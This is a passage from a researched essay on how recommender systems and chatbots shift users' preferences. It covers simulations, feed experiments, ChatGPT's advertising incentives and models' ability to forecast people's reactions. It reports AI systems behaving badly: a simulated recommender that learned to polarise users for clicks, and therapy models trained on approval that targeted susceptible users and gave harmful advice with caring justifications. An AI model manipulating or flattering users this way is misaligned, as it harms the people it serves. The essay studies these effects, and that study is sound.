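In one test, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. In each round it cooperates or defects, and its reward is

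*R = (1 if it cooperated last round) − (½ if it cooperates now) − ½*

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round and lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects averages −½ per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the agent to count only the current round's reward, so it should defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did. They then added population-based training, the outer loop from the two-number experiment, which copies the best learners. With large populations, the agents often cooperated. Cooperation is a failure in this test because it means a supposedly short-sighted learner is giving up reward now for more reward later.

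The outer loop can have this effect because it compares learners after several rounds, by which time earlier cooperation has raised their rewards. But Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, mostly cooperated in three of five runs even without an outer loop. An agent that usually repeats its last action tends to cooperate just after it has cooperated. The earlier move makes rewards high at that point, but Q-learning partly credits them to the current move. A developer therefore can't guarantee short-sighted behaviour by counting only immediate reward.

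Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. At each step a user arrives, and more loyal types of user arrive more often. A small neural network chooses which type of article to put at the top, and the user clicks on an article according to her interests. Her type's loyalty then rises or falls depending on how much the top article interests that type, and the type's interest in the article's topic always rises. The network's score depended only on how accurately it predicted clicks.

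In 20 pairs of runs, population-based training made the network accurate sooner. It also changed the user base and users' interests faster, and changed those interests more overall. Among networks more than 60% accurate, those trained this way had shifted users more than equally accurate networks with ordinary training. The researchers had designed the simulation so that some shift was certain, and they found that population-based training increased it.

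They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment, so when one learner changes its users, the next one benefits. This worked well in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

Companies also have an outer loop. According to Milli and colleagues, platforms run trials of ranking algorithms to find which ones retain users. Even if each version learned only from immediate clicks, a company that always kept the version with the most returning users would select for whatever made them return, including changes in the users. This is an inference from the experiments, which didn't test a real company's trials.

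### Simulated recommenders that plan ahead

Some platforms train recommenders directly for long-term engagement, usually with reinforcement learning. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that before a company releases a new recommender, it should estimate how the system would change people's preferences. They represent a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers *u_t* and an item as a list of the same length, *x_t*. The item's value to the user is *x_t · u_t*, calculated by multiplying corresponding entries and adding the results.

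Their method first trains a model on records of what a platform offered and what users chose. The model predicts how preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody has used yet. The researchers then compare this development with one they consider safe:

*D = Σ_t E[x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t(safe)]*

The formula scores the same items twice, once by the preferences the user develops and once by those she would otherwise have had (*E* stands for the expected value). If the woman now values each video about relatives at 0.9 but would otherwise have valued it at 0.3, each one adds the difference, 0.6. The researchers use two stand-ins for what she would otherwise have wanted: her preferences at the start and those she would have developed with random recommendations.

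The researchers tested the method on simulated users who drift towards preferences that they expect the recommender to satisfy more easily. The table shows the total value of the items users chose, measured by three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | By current preferences (engagement) | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
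| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but with items that had negative value by users' initial preferences. Penalising unsafe shifts by adding the two stand-ins to the training objective reversed this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30%, which would matter to a company that depends on engagement and leaves the penalised recommender below the short-sighted one. The short-sighted recommender moved preferences in the same direction as the long-term one, but less, so a shorter horizon reduces the influence without removing it.

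A real company can't observe its users' true preferences. The researchers' learned model still ranked the penalised recommender higher, but it overrated the unpenalised one, estimating its total across the three measures at 8.91 when the true total was 6.33. The penalty can also count against a recommender for changes that users welcome, such as discovering jazz.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) offers a definition of user tampering that requires no intention by the system and could also apply to chatbots. Tampering is *learnable* if the system can raise its reward by changing a user's opinions. A system *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have taught it to make if recommendations couldn't change opinions.

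In one simulation, a recommender offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Articles from the opposing side make left- and right-wing users more likely to click on their own side's articles. The recommender receives only six counts, none of which represents an opinion: how often it has offered each source and how often the user has clicked on it.

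The recommender still learned to polarise people. During roughly the first quarter of the articles, it identified which way the user leaned. In the second quarter, it mostly offered articles from the opposing side, which got few clicks. In the second half, it offered articles from the user's own side and got the extra clicks. It didn't do this with the centrist user, because its recommendations couldn't usefully change that user's opinions.

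For comparison, Kasirzadeh and Evans used a crude method that picked sources at random for ten articles and then kept using the one that had done best. This method earned about as much reward as the polarising strategy, but repeated training runs still produced the polarising one. That is a reason to be cautious about the argument that developers needn't worry when manipulation brings little extra reward.

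The results of these studies all come from simulations in which the researchers wrote the rule for how content changes people. They show what training can do if people follow such a rule. Researchers have to change real feeds to learn whether people do.

### What happens when researchers change real feeds

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement ranking shows people what they say they want. In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 US Twitter users. One was the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and the other was the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order.

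The tweets Twitter's algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more political hostility (0.24), and they made readers feel worse about the opposing side (0.17). Readers wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall (0.06), but wanted its political tweets less (0.18). Twitter's own trials had found that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the site, so time spent is a poor measure of whether people want the political content they get.

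Relying on what users say they want can reduce their exposure to opposing views. When the researchers re-ranked the tweets by users' stated preferences, anger and partisanship fell, but mostly because users saw fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The woman might likewise say she would rather not hear her sister's version. Users reported their feelings right after each tweet, so the study can't show whether those feelings lasted.

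Experiments that measured attitudes later have mostly found little change. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a platform that imitates YouTube. An earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), covers three of the experiments and describes the design. A week after a first survey, participants watched a video on gun control or the minimum wage, then repeatedly chose the next video from four recommendations. Some received recommendations that mostly shared the last video's slant, while others received an even mix. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had little effect on their opinions.

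Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania. The result is good evidence against rapid polarisation, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't rule out effects from years of viewing or effects in a few susceptible people.

Changes to social media feeds that target hostility have had more effect than changes to the ideological mix. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) summarise both kinds of experiment in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Studies in collaboration with Meta restored chronological feeds or reduced content from like-minded sources on its platforms, and found no effect on polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move polarising posts down people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter). After ten days, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one had narrowed by 2.1 degrees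 on a 100-point scale. In a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert cautioned that this was a short-term effect during the most heated phase of the 2024 US election.

Stray and colleagues then ran a larger and longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. Over six months around the same election, participants saw either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One favoured posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, and another added news from credible sources. Together, the alternatives narrowed the warmth gap by about 1.5 degrees and lowered a broader index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. These effects are small, although the warmth gap in the US has grown by an average of only 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades.

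Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. A less divisive feed therefore doesn't always reduce engagement. Participants reported slightly worse experiences, however, and their well-being didn't change. The final survey took place while the alternative feeds were still running, so the study doesn't show whether the effect would last after they ended.

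The strongest evidence of a lasting effect comes from another experiment on X. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users (4,965 of them, according to Nature Asia) to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. They found that switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching in the other direction had little effect.

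The researchers attribute this asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following them after it was turned off. Part of the lasting effect therefore came from a stored list of accounts that kept supplying similar content, much as a chatbot's stored profile can lead it to repeat a user's old view back to them. People who already used the algorithmic feed may also have differed in other ways from those who didn't, which could account for some of the asymmetry. The experiment found no effect on party identification. The University of St.Gallen suggests that deeper identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues, so a seven-week experiment may reveal little about dispositions.

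### Where chatbots differ from feeds

| | Recommender system | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Selects existing posts or videos | Writes a reply to the user's message |
| Training signal | Clicks, likes and viewing time on single items | Occasional ratings of replies or conversations, alongside other rewards |
| Optimisation horizon | Immediate engagement, and increasingly long-term engagement | Usually approval of a reply or a conversation |
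| Knowledge of the user | A record of past behaviour | What the user has written, plus any stored profile |
| Choice of topic | Mostly the system, though users choose whom to follow | Mostly the user |
| Reason for the output | Usually just a score | Can write a reason, which may not be the real one |

Some of these differences make chatbots riskier, and others make them safer. A video app can show the woman a film about cruel sisters only if someone has made one, but a chatbot can use the details she has just supplied to write that her own sister was cruel at that particular dinner. A feed, however, also affects the people who make content, because they learn to produce what the algorithm rewards. A private chat doesn't have this effect, because no creators compete to appear in it. Experiments that change the feeds of a few thousand users miss most of the effect on creators.

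For now, the training signal and its short horizon give chatbots some protection against learning the strategy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. To learn it, a system needs training that connects an unpopular recommendation with extra clicks many steps later. If a developer rewards each reply separately, training can't easily connect a reply a user disliked on Monday with one she loved on Friday, though the chatbot can still learn to flatter her on both days. Rewarding whole conversations would lengthen the horizon somewhat, and rewarding the user's return a month later would remove most of the protection.

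Chatbots also receive a different kind of information. A recommender may have a record that a user watched three videos about estrangement at one in the morning, but no indication of why. A chatbot may have her own account of what happened and what she fears, which is more useful both for helping her and for finding the reply she most wants to hear.

The woman brings up her sister herself, which limits how far a chatbot can steer her, whereas a feed can introduce family estrangement to someone who never asked about it. But she also brings her own framing, and the earlier evidence suggests that models often accept it. People also choose much of what they get from feeds. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and outside links, which makes it harder to blame the recommender.

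Unlike a recommender system, a chatbot can respond when a user asks why it gave an answer. The simulated political recommender, for example, had no way to explain why it showed right-wing articles to left-wing readers. But a chatbot's stated reasons need checking against its behaviour, because the therapy models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval wrote caring justifications for harmful advice. Based on Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a researcher could do this by training one model with simulated users whose views respond to its answers and another with users whose views stay fixed, then comparing the two models' advice.

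### Return visits and advertising in ChatGPT

Whether chatbots come to resemble feeds depends largely on what their developers measure and reward. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. OpenAI also tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, which it considers a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But return visits are a form of engagement, so they can't show whether the chats are good for users.

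Advertising gives OpenAI another reason to want people to use ChatGPT. In January 2026, OpenAI published principles for ads in ChatGPT (quoted in Reece, 2026). It says that ads don't influence answers, that it keeps conversations private from advertisers, that it doesn't "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and that it puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue.

An ad pilot began on 9 February and a self-service advertiser platform opened on 5 May, according to Coinlive. OpenAI says the ads help pay for the Free tier and the low-cost Go tier, and free users can opt out in exchange for fewer daily messages. OpenAI's ad policy initially limits ads mainly to categories such as household goods, travel and education, and restricts sensitive ones such as dating. It defines "personal vulnerability" to include loneliness and relationship distress, which would probably cover many of the woman's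 evening conversations.

Critics doubt that the promises will hold. According to a commentary in Advisor Perspectives (2026), the pledge on time spent is harder to keep than those on ads and personal data. Reece argues that once a company makes money from ads, it is hard not to optimise for more of them. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model's answers to put accuracy before profit if its developer had trained it to generate advertising revenue. The question is fair but hypothetical, and it isn't evidence that OpenAI has trained a model that way.

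If longer chats create more room for ads, OpenAI has a business incentive to make chats longer. That incentive is separate from the model's training objective, which determines which answers training makes more likely. The incentive changes the model's answers only if someone acts on it. The company could reward long conversations in training, instruct the model to keep people talking, or choose between candidate versions by how much people use them.

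OpenAI's pledge appears to rule out rewarding time spent, but it is less clear about return visits and about how the company chooses between versions. OpenAI has said that its pre-launch trials compare versions partly by usage patterns, and in the GPT‑4o case favourable trial results outweighed testers' doubts. If versions with more returning users are more likely to launch, OpenAI could select for return visits even if its training never rewards them. This would resemble the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, with the company's staff doing the selecting instead of an algorithm.

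Harmful training doesn't require advertising either, since the sycophantic GPT‑4o update came well before the first ads in ChatGPT. Subscriptions create mixed incentives too. With a flat monthly fee, an extra conversation uses computing power and earns the company nothing, but someone who feels understood may be more likely to renew. OpenAI expects people who find ChatGPT helpful to subscribe. Anthropic says it aims to avoid compulsive use, but that aim concerns Claude's behaviour, so readers can't tell from it which usage figures the company considers before a launch.

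Outside researchers could learn more from a developer's launch records than from its advertising policy. The records would show which usage figures counted in each launch decision. Researchers could then test whether the versions that scored best on those figures also agreed more readily with users about the users' own conduct.

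## Whether a model can predict how its answer will change a person

The political recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation polarised people without any forecast of their opinions. A chatbot could harden the woman against her sister in the same blind way, but it can't reliably avoid doing so without some estimate of what each possible reply would do to her. Making that estimate takes four steps:

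1. Infer her present state, such as how sure she is that her sister meant to humiliate her.
2. Predict how she would react to each reply the model might give.
3. Predict what happens if she gets replies of that kind every evening for weeks.
4. Compare the replies and choose one.

Current models infer people's states well and predict a group's average reaction fairly well. There is much less evidence that they can predict one person's reaction, and hardly any that they can predict effects that build up over weeks. But choosing between replies takes less knowledge of the individual than one might expect.

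### Inferring what the user believes and feels

*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and feelings to others. A common test of it uses a false belief: someone leaves an object in one container, another person moves it while she is away, and the test-taker predicts where she will look. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a test of this kind on OpenAI's models. GPT-5 assigned a probability of about 100% to the container where she had left the object. GPT-4o assigned it 43% in one condition and about 77% in others.

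*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested models on transcripts of real conversations in which people counselled, comforted or tried to persuade one another. After reading an excerpt, a model had to choose which of four descriptions fitted a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust. GPT-5 chose correctly 93% to 95% of the time. It did worst on trust, at 84%, compared with at least 95% on each of the other five. Trust matters in the woman's case because it affects whether she takes a reply as one opinion or as the final answer.

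Models can also infer more lasting traits. *The AI interviewer* cites work by Peters and colleagues in which language models inferred users' scores on five broad dimensions of personality from ordinary chats better than earlier methods did. Mitchell and colleagues caution that, without proper validation, psychological scores that software derives from text are only weak approximations that hold in a particular context.

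### Using the inferred state

A model that correctly infers what someone believes may still fail to use that inference. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must then say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gets 50%. A revised version of the paper added newer models.

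| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Guessing on a two-way question would score about 50%, so GPT-4o's 15% is too low to be guesswork. It was consistently judging Mary by what the reader of the story knows. A chatbot could make the same mistake with the woman if it correctly identified her belief that her sister acted out of malice, but still predicted her reaction to a gentle hint as if she were open to other explanations.

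Part of the problem is that models have the information but don't use it. When Gu and colleagues put a model's own answer about awareness back into the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for predicting behaviour rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, and its score for judging behaviour rose from 24.9% to 84.1%. GPT-4o improved less with the reminder and still judged only 42.2% of the actions correctly.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found a similar pattern in small open models. Llama-3.1-8B recognised mental states in 99.4% of the stories but predicted behaviour correctly in only 28.9%, which rose to 63.2% with a reminder. Giving it solved examples instead raised its accuracy on behaviour questions to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy on judgement questions from 26.2% to 14.0%. Gu and colleagues had measured the same model at 88.1% on mental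 states and 38.5% on behaviour. Both studies found the gap, but its size evidently depends on how researchers run the test.

*DialToM* has a harder forecasting task. The model reads a description of a speaker's mental state, without the conversation it came from, and picks the real continuation from four similar options. GPT-5 got 15% to 17% right, below the 25% expected from guessing, while Gemini 3 Pro got 80% to 87%. On a sample of 20 questions, a professional counsellor got all 20 right, and Gemini 3 Pro and an expert who worked on the paper each got 16.

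GPT-5's poor result came from an unusual task, which withheld some of the conversation and offered similar options. When Yadav and colleagues replaced the similar options with continuations from unrelated conversations, GPT-5's score rose to 95% on one set of counselling dialogues. Models also did better when given more of the original conversation. Yadav and colleagues regard using this context as a shortcut, since a model can match topics without reasoning about anyone's state of mind. A deployed chatbot does have the conversation and may use whatever helps, but the reactions it needs to tell apart can be very similar. The woman might answer "I suppose you're right" because she has softened or because she has stopped listening.

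Other results are just as uneven. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) found that GPT-5 formed accurate beliefs about its opponents in repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. *EnactToM* (2026) places models in simulated rooms where each agent sees only part of what is happening, and several models scored substantially higher on questions about beliefs than on tasks that required acting on those beliefs. More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models generally did no better than comparable models without a reasoning trace, and that pushing OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason harder lowered their scores. Neither *SimpleToM* nor *DialToM* includes the newest models, and the large difference between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro suggests that the newest models' results would be hard to predict.

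### Predicting the average reaction

Stories about mouldy crisps test reasoning about invented people. Researchers have also compared models' predictions with what real people did in experiments.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative US samples. They gave GPT-4 each experiment's materials and had it answer as a range of Americans would. They took the difference between its simulated answers in two conditions as its prediction of the effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated with the real results at 0.85, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Human forecasters did no better. For a single large study of emotions and gender, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, found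 a correlation of 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

A model's predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still be far too large. If three replies would move people by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect, but every prediction is double the true effect. The Nature version of *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern, in which GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the study, says the predicted effects were about twice the real ones. A model with this bias could tell which reply would influence the woman more, but it would overestimate the influence of both.

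The Nature version also covers a second set of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, large projects that test many interventions at once. Correlations were lower there, though comparable to those of pooled experts. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, which observe people outside the survey or laboratory. The method did worse on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Family advice often involves social norms, so reactions to it may be harder to predict.

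Two objections apply to much of this work. The first is that a model may have seen the results in training. Ashokkumar and colleagues partly answer this, because correlations stayed high for studies that were still unpublished at GPT-4's cutoff. The second is that a simulated crowd may give lifelike answers without reacting to the experiment as real people would. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, a 2026 critique, makes this objection.

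Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, goes further on both points. She gave models the plans economists had registered before their experiments, asked them directly for the size of each effect, and compared the forecasts with results first made public after each model's training cutoff. The most recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers.

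| Error, in standard deviations | GPT-6 Astra | Average effect in the other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.053 | 0.082 |
| Mean | 0.098 | 0.122 |

Half of Astra's forecasts were within about a twentieth of a standard deviation of the reported effect. Astra clearly beat a crude guess, but not by a huge margin, partly because most effects in economics are small. It also exaggerated effects much less than GPT-4 did. Where Astra forecast an effect 0.10 larger, the reported effect was about 0.086 larger on average. Vivalt also asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and they roughly did. The ranges were wider for effects that proved harder to predict, so a chatbot could use the width of its range to decide when to reply more cautiously. Forecasts were more accurate when the plan was longer.

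The three-week trial of agreeable chatbots gives a sense of what such errors mean for the woman. The shift towards taking personal problems to an AI in that trial was 0.19 standard deviations, and Astra's average error of 0.098 would be about half of that. Vivalt's models also had a detailed plan that specified the treatment, participants and outcome, whereas a chatbot has a few messages and must decide for itself which outcome to forecast.

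The influence of chatbots may also be especially hard to predict. Most of the experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed wrongly expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people's choices apart. A model that learned from what such experts write could easily make the same mistake. A good test would be to have a model predict the results of experiments on agreeable chatbots published after its training cutoff. Those experiments would be much closer to the question than most of the ones in Vivalt's sample.

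### From the average to one person

An accurate estimate of an answer's average effect can be wrong for nearly every user. Suppose a probing question makes half of users one point more willing to apologise and the other half one point less willing. The average effect is zero, even though every user changed by one point.

To predict how different people will react, a model has to predict *interactions*, which are cases where an effect depends on another factor, such as a trait of the person. Models have been weaker at this. *The AI interviewer* describes a study in which Cui and colleagues ran GPT-4 through 154 psychology experiments and found that it reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. The Nature study found that GPT-4 was broadly accurate across demographic groups, although according to Bickley it did somewhat better for white and Republican samples.

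Some researchers have tried to simulate particular people with *digital twins*, language models that answer in the role of one real person, using a long record of what that person has said or chosen. Park and colleagues built early examples in 2024. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) summarises a later collection, Twin-2K-500, which has more than 500 responses per person. The collection's basic twins predicted people's answers with 71.7% accuracy, about 87.7% of the accuracy with which people repeated their own answers when asked again. The twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that researchers checked.

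*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports much less encouraging results. Its twins captured individuals only minimally better than "empty personas", which are simulated respondents with no personal record. Both findings can be right. If 70% of people would say yes to a question, a program that always says yes is right about 70% of the time without using any information about the individuals. High accuracy is evidence of knowledge about a person only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy of giving the typical answer.

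The same study found that twins were slightly better at sorting people, such as into higher and lower scorers on a measure, than at predicting their exact answers. It also found that twins give more rational and better-informed answers than the people they imitate. The woman's twin might therefore reject flattery that she would accept, and a chatbot that relied on the twin would then underestimate the risk.

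Even a perfect twin in these tests would have shown only that it could predict a person's answers. The model needs to predict a difference:

*effect on her = Y(question) − Y(agreement)*

*Y(question)* could be how willing she is to call her sister after the chatbot asks her a probing question, and *Y(agreement)* how willing she is after it agrees with her. She receives only one reply, so nobody can observe both values. Randomly assigning the two replies across many users lets researchers estimate the average difference between them, but not the difference for her.

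Researchers can still test individual forecasts indirectly. They could ask a model which users will react most strongly to agreement, randomly assign users to receive agreeing or non-agreeing replies, and check whether agreement has a larger effect on the users the model picked. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, existing benchmarks mainly test whether digital twins can predict answers they haven't seen or reproduce patterns of behaviour.

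### What weeks of replies do

Researchers have the least evidence about the effects of repeated conversations. Language researchers have mostly evaluated single sessions, so Mitchell and colleagues call for datasets that follow people's conversations with AI over long periods, and for measures of how those people change. Without such records, there is little data for teaching a model to predict these changes or for checking its predictions.

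Predicting the effect of a single conversation and multiplying it can overestimate the long-term effect. In the three-week trial, the shift towards AI advice came early and then held. A model that forecast a shift of 0.37 points in the first week and added the same amount each week would have predicted 1.11 points by the end, about three times what the trial found. Multiplying can also underestimate the effect, since a habit could take months to form and not show up in the first week.

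Simulations can also depend on a language model's estimates of how answers change people. Tamai and Dan (2026), in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, simulated 20 students who chat, quarrel and, when stressed, may consult either a friend or an AI counsellor. After each consultation, a second call to the language model estimated the change in the student's stress, happiness, self-reliance, sociability and dependence on AI. The program added up these changes over 50 simulated days. In all ten classrooms, a counsellor instructed to affirm students left them more dependent on AI and less self-reliant than students without one.

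The affirming counsellor also seemed to reduce stress slightly. But when the researchers shrank the language model's estimated changes to 30% or 10% of their size, the affirmed students were more stressed than those without an AI. A consultation with the AI takes the place of a talk with a friend, and with the smaller estimates, the friend relieved more stress than the AI did. So an exaggeration like the twofold one found in GPT-4's forecasts could make a long-term prediction wrong about the direction of an effect as well as its size.

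Tamai and Dan stress that their numbers don't measure effects on real people. Some of the results follow directly from the simulation's rules. For example, a simulated student's self-reliance rises a little every time she talks to a friend or keeps a worry to herself, so students who turn to the AI miss those gains whatever it says to them.

### Choosing a reply without knowing who is at risk

A model that can't predict how a particular user will react may still be able to choose a good reply. It can consider everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the reply that would work best across all of them.

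The following numbers are invented. Suppose 1,000 people write that they walked out of a family dinner and ask whether they were right. For 980 of them, it was an ordinary bad evening. The other 20 are in a harmful pattern, and each time the model agrees with them, they become more likely to cut off another relative. The model could simply agree, or it could agree that leaving was understandable and ask one probing question, such as how a sister who was there would describe the evening. A positive number means the reply leaves a person better off, and a negative number means it leaves them worse off.

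| | 980 ordinary users | 20 users in a harmful pattern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | +1 each | −60 each | 980 − 1,200 = −220 |
| Agreement with one question | +0.8 each | −10 each | 784 − 200 = +584 |

The question slightly annoys 980 people and spares 20 people most of the harm. The model can work this out without knowing who the 20 are. Models predict averages best, and this calculation requires only a rough estimate of how common the pattern is and how each reply affects people with and without it.

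If the model could identify the 20, it could save the question for them, and the total would rise to 980 − 200 = 780. But an imperfect guess can be worse than none. Say that it correctly flags 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 98 of the others, which would be a respectable result for a medical screening test. The total is then

*882 × 1 + 98 × 0.8 − 16 × 10 − 4 × 60 = 560.4*

This is less than the 584 from asking everyone, because the four people it misses get plain agreement. Identifying people is also risky, because the models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval learned to pick out susceptible users and give them answers that pleased them.

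The choice does depend on the estimates, and some matter more than others.

| Change to the assumptions | Plain agreement | Agreement with one question |
|---|---|---|
| Both harms are half as large | +380 | +684 |
| Agreement does a harm of 15 instead of 60 | +680 | +584 |
| Only 3 people are in the pattern | +817 | +768 |

An exaggeration as large as GPT-4's wouldn't change the decision here, as the first row shows. But the better reply changes if fewer than about four people in 1,000 have the pattern. It is hard to tell whether a message falls below that threshold, partly because the rate depends on what counts as a harmful pattern. Sharma and colleagues found rates for Claude from under one conversation in 1,000 to about 80 in 1,000, depending on severity and topic, and a moderate case would presumably involve much less harm than −60.

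Adding up the numbers also requires assuming that a small benefit to many people can outweigh a large harm to a few, or the reverse, and no forecast can settle that. The calculation covers only one message. If the woman gets the same probing question forty evenings in a row, she may stop reading it, and the figure of −10 would no longer be accurate.

### Why skill at persuasion isn't foresight

A model that can change people's minds may still be unable to predict how they will change. Chatbots are persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

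Such results show influence, which training can select for without foresight, as it did in Krueger and colleagues' two-number learners. To demonstrate foresight, a model would have to state in advance how likely each person was to donate after each of several appeals, and researchers would have to compare those forecasts with who donated. A high success rate wouldn't be enough, because a model that always used its most effective appeal could raise a lot of money without being able to predict who would refuse.

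Persuasion experiments also measure the outcome the persuader intended, but in the woman's case the effects that matter most are unintended. A chatbot that talked her into apologising would count as persuasive even if it could not foresee that she would resent the apology a month later. Mitchell and colleagues add that research on manipulation has focused on single sessions, while persuasion spread over many sessions is subtler and harder to detect.

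A model can also predict a message's effect without trying to persuade anyone. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model which refuses to write such posts might still pick the most effective ones from an existing set. A chatbot would need this ability to rank messages by their likely effect to avoid harmful replies, and someone else could use the same ability to find them.

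### What better forecasting would not fix

Human forecasters can improve by finding out how their predictions turned out. A deployed model seldom gets that feedback. Its developer could collect follow-up data and train on it, but a later report from the woman would give only her side, and whether a phone call goes well depends largely on her sister.

Some choices change the person who makes them. Philosophers call a choice *transformative* if the chooser can't know beforehand what the outcome will be worth to her. Becoming a parent is a standard example. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that AI can't provide this knowledge, even if it draws the right conclusions from all the available data, because the relevant data don't exist. Breaking with a sister permanently may be such a choice. A model could perhaps forecast how many people in the chooser's position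 later say they are glad they did it, but their answers would reflect values they had acquired since the break.

A forecast can also come true because the system that made it has changed the person. Villiger, who takes this point from Sharadin, gives the example of a film service that keeps recommending one type of film until the viewer comes to like it. A chatbot that predicts the woman will want a verdict, and gives her one for forty evenings, may become very accurate about her. That accuracy would not be evidence that it had identified what she originally wanted. To tell whether the model predicted her wants or shaped them, researchers would need to send some users, at random, replies the model would not have chosen, and check its forecasts for those replies.

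As with the therapy models that Williams and colleagues trained, a reasoning trace is weak evidence of what drove the answer. The forecast in it can also be wrong. In one of Gu and colleagues' stories, a venomous snake is hidden in Emily's toolbox, and the model has to predict what a neighbour who sees her carrying the toolbox will do. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour would put safety first and call animal control, overlooking that the neighbour can't see the snake. *DialToM* does provide some evidence that traces can contain useful reasoning. When a weaker model, Mistral 24B, read Gemini 3 Pro's traces with references to the answer options masked, its score on the counselling questions rose from 6% to 60%, while GPT-5's traces barely helped. This shows that Gemini's reasoning was good enough for another model to use, but not that Gemini's own answers depended on it. Researchers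 could test whether they did by editing the forecast in a trace, for instance from "she will probably call her sister" to "she probably won't", and seeing whether the reply changes.

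## Which of a user's changing preferences should count

Suppose a model could predict people's reactions without error. The woman asks whether she was right to leave the dinner. If the model agrees with her every evening, she will have broken with her sister by the summer and will be glad she did. If it keeps asking how her sister would tell the story, the two will have made up by then, and she will be glad of that. Even perfect predictions wouldn't settle which reply is better for her, because the model's choice determines which preferences she will have when she looks back.

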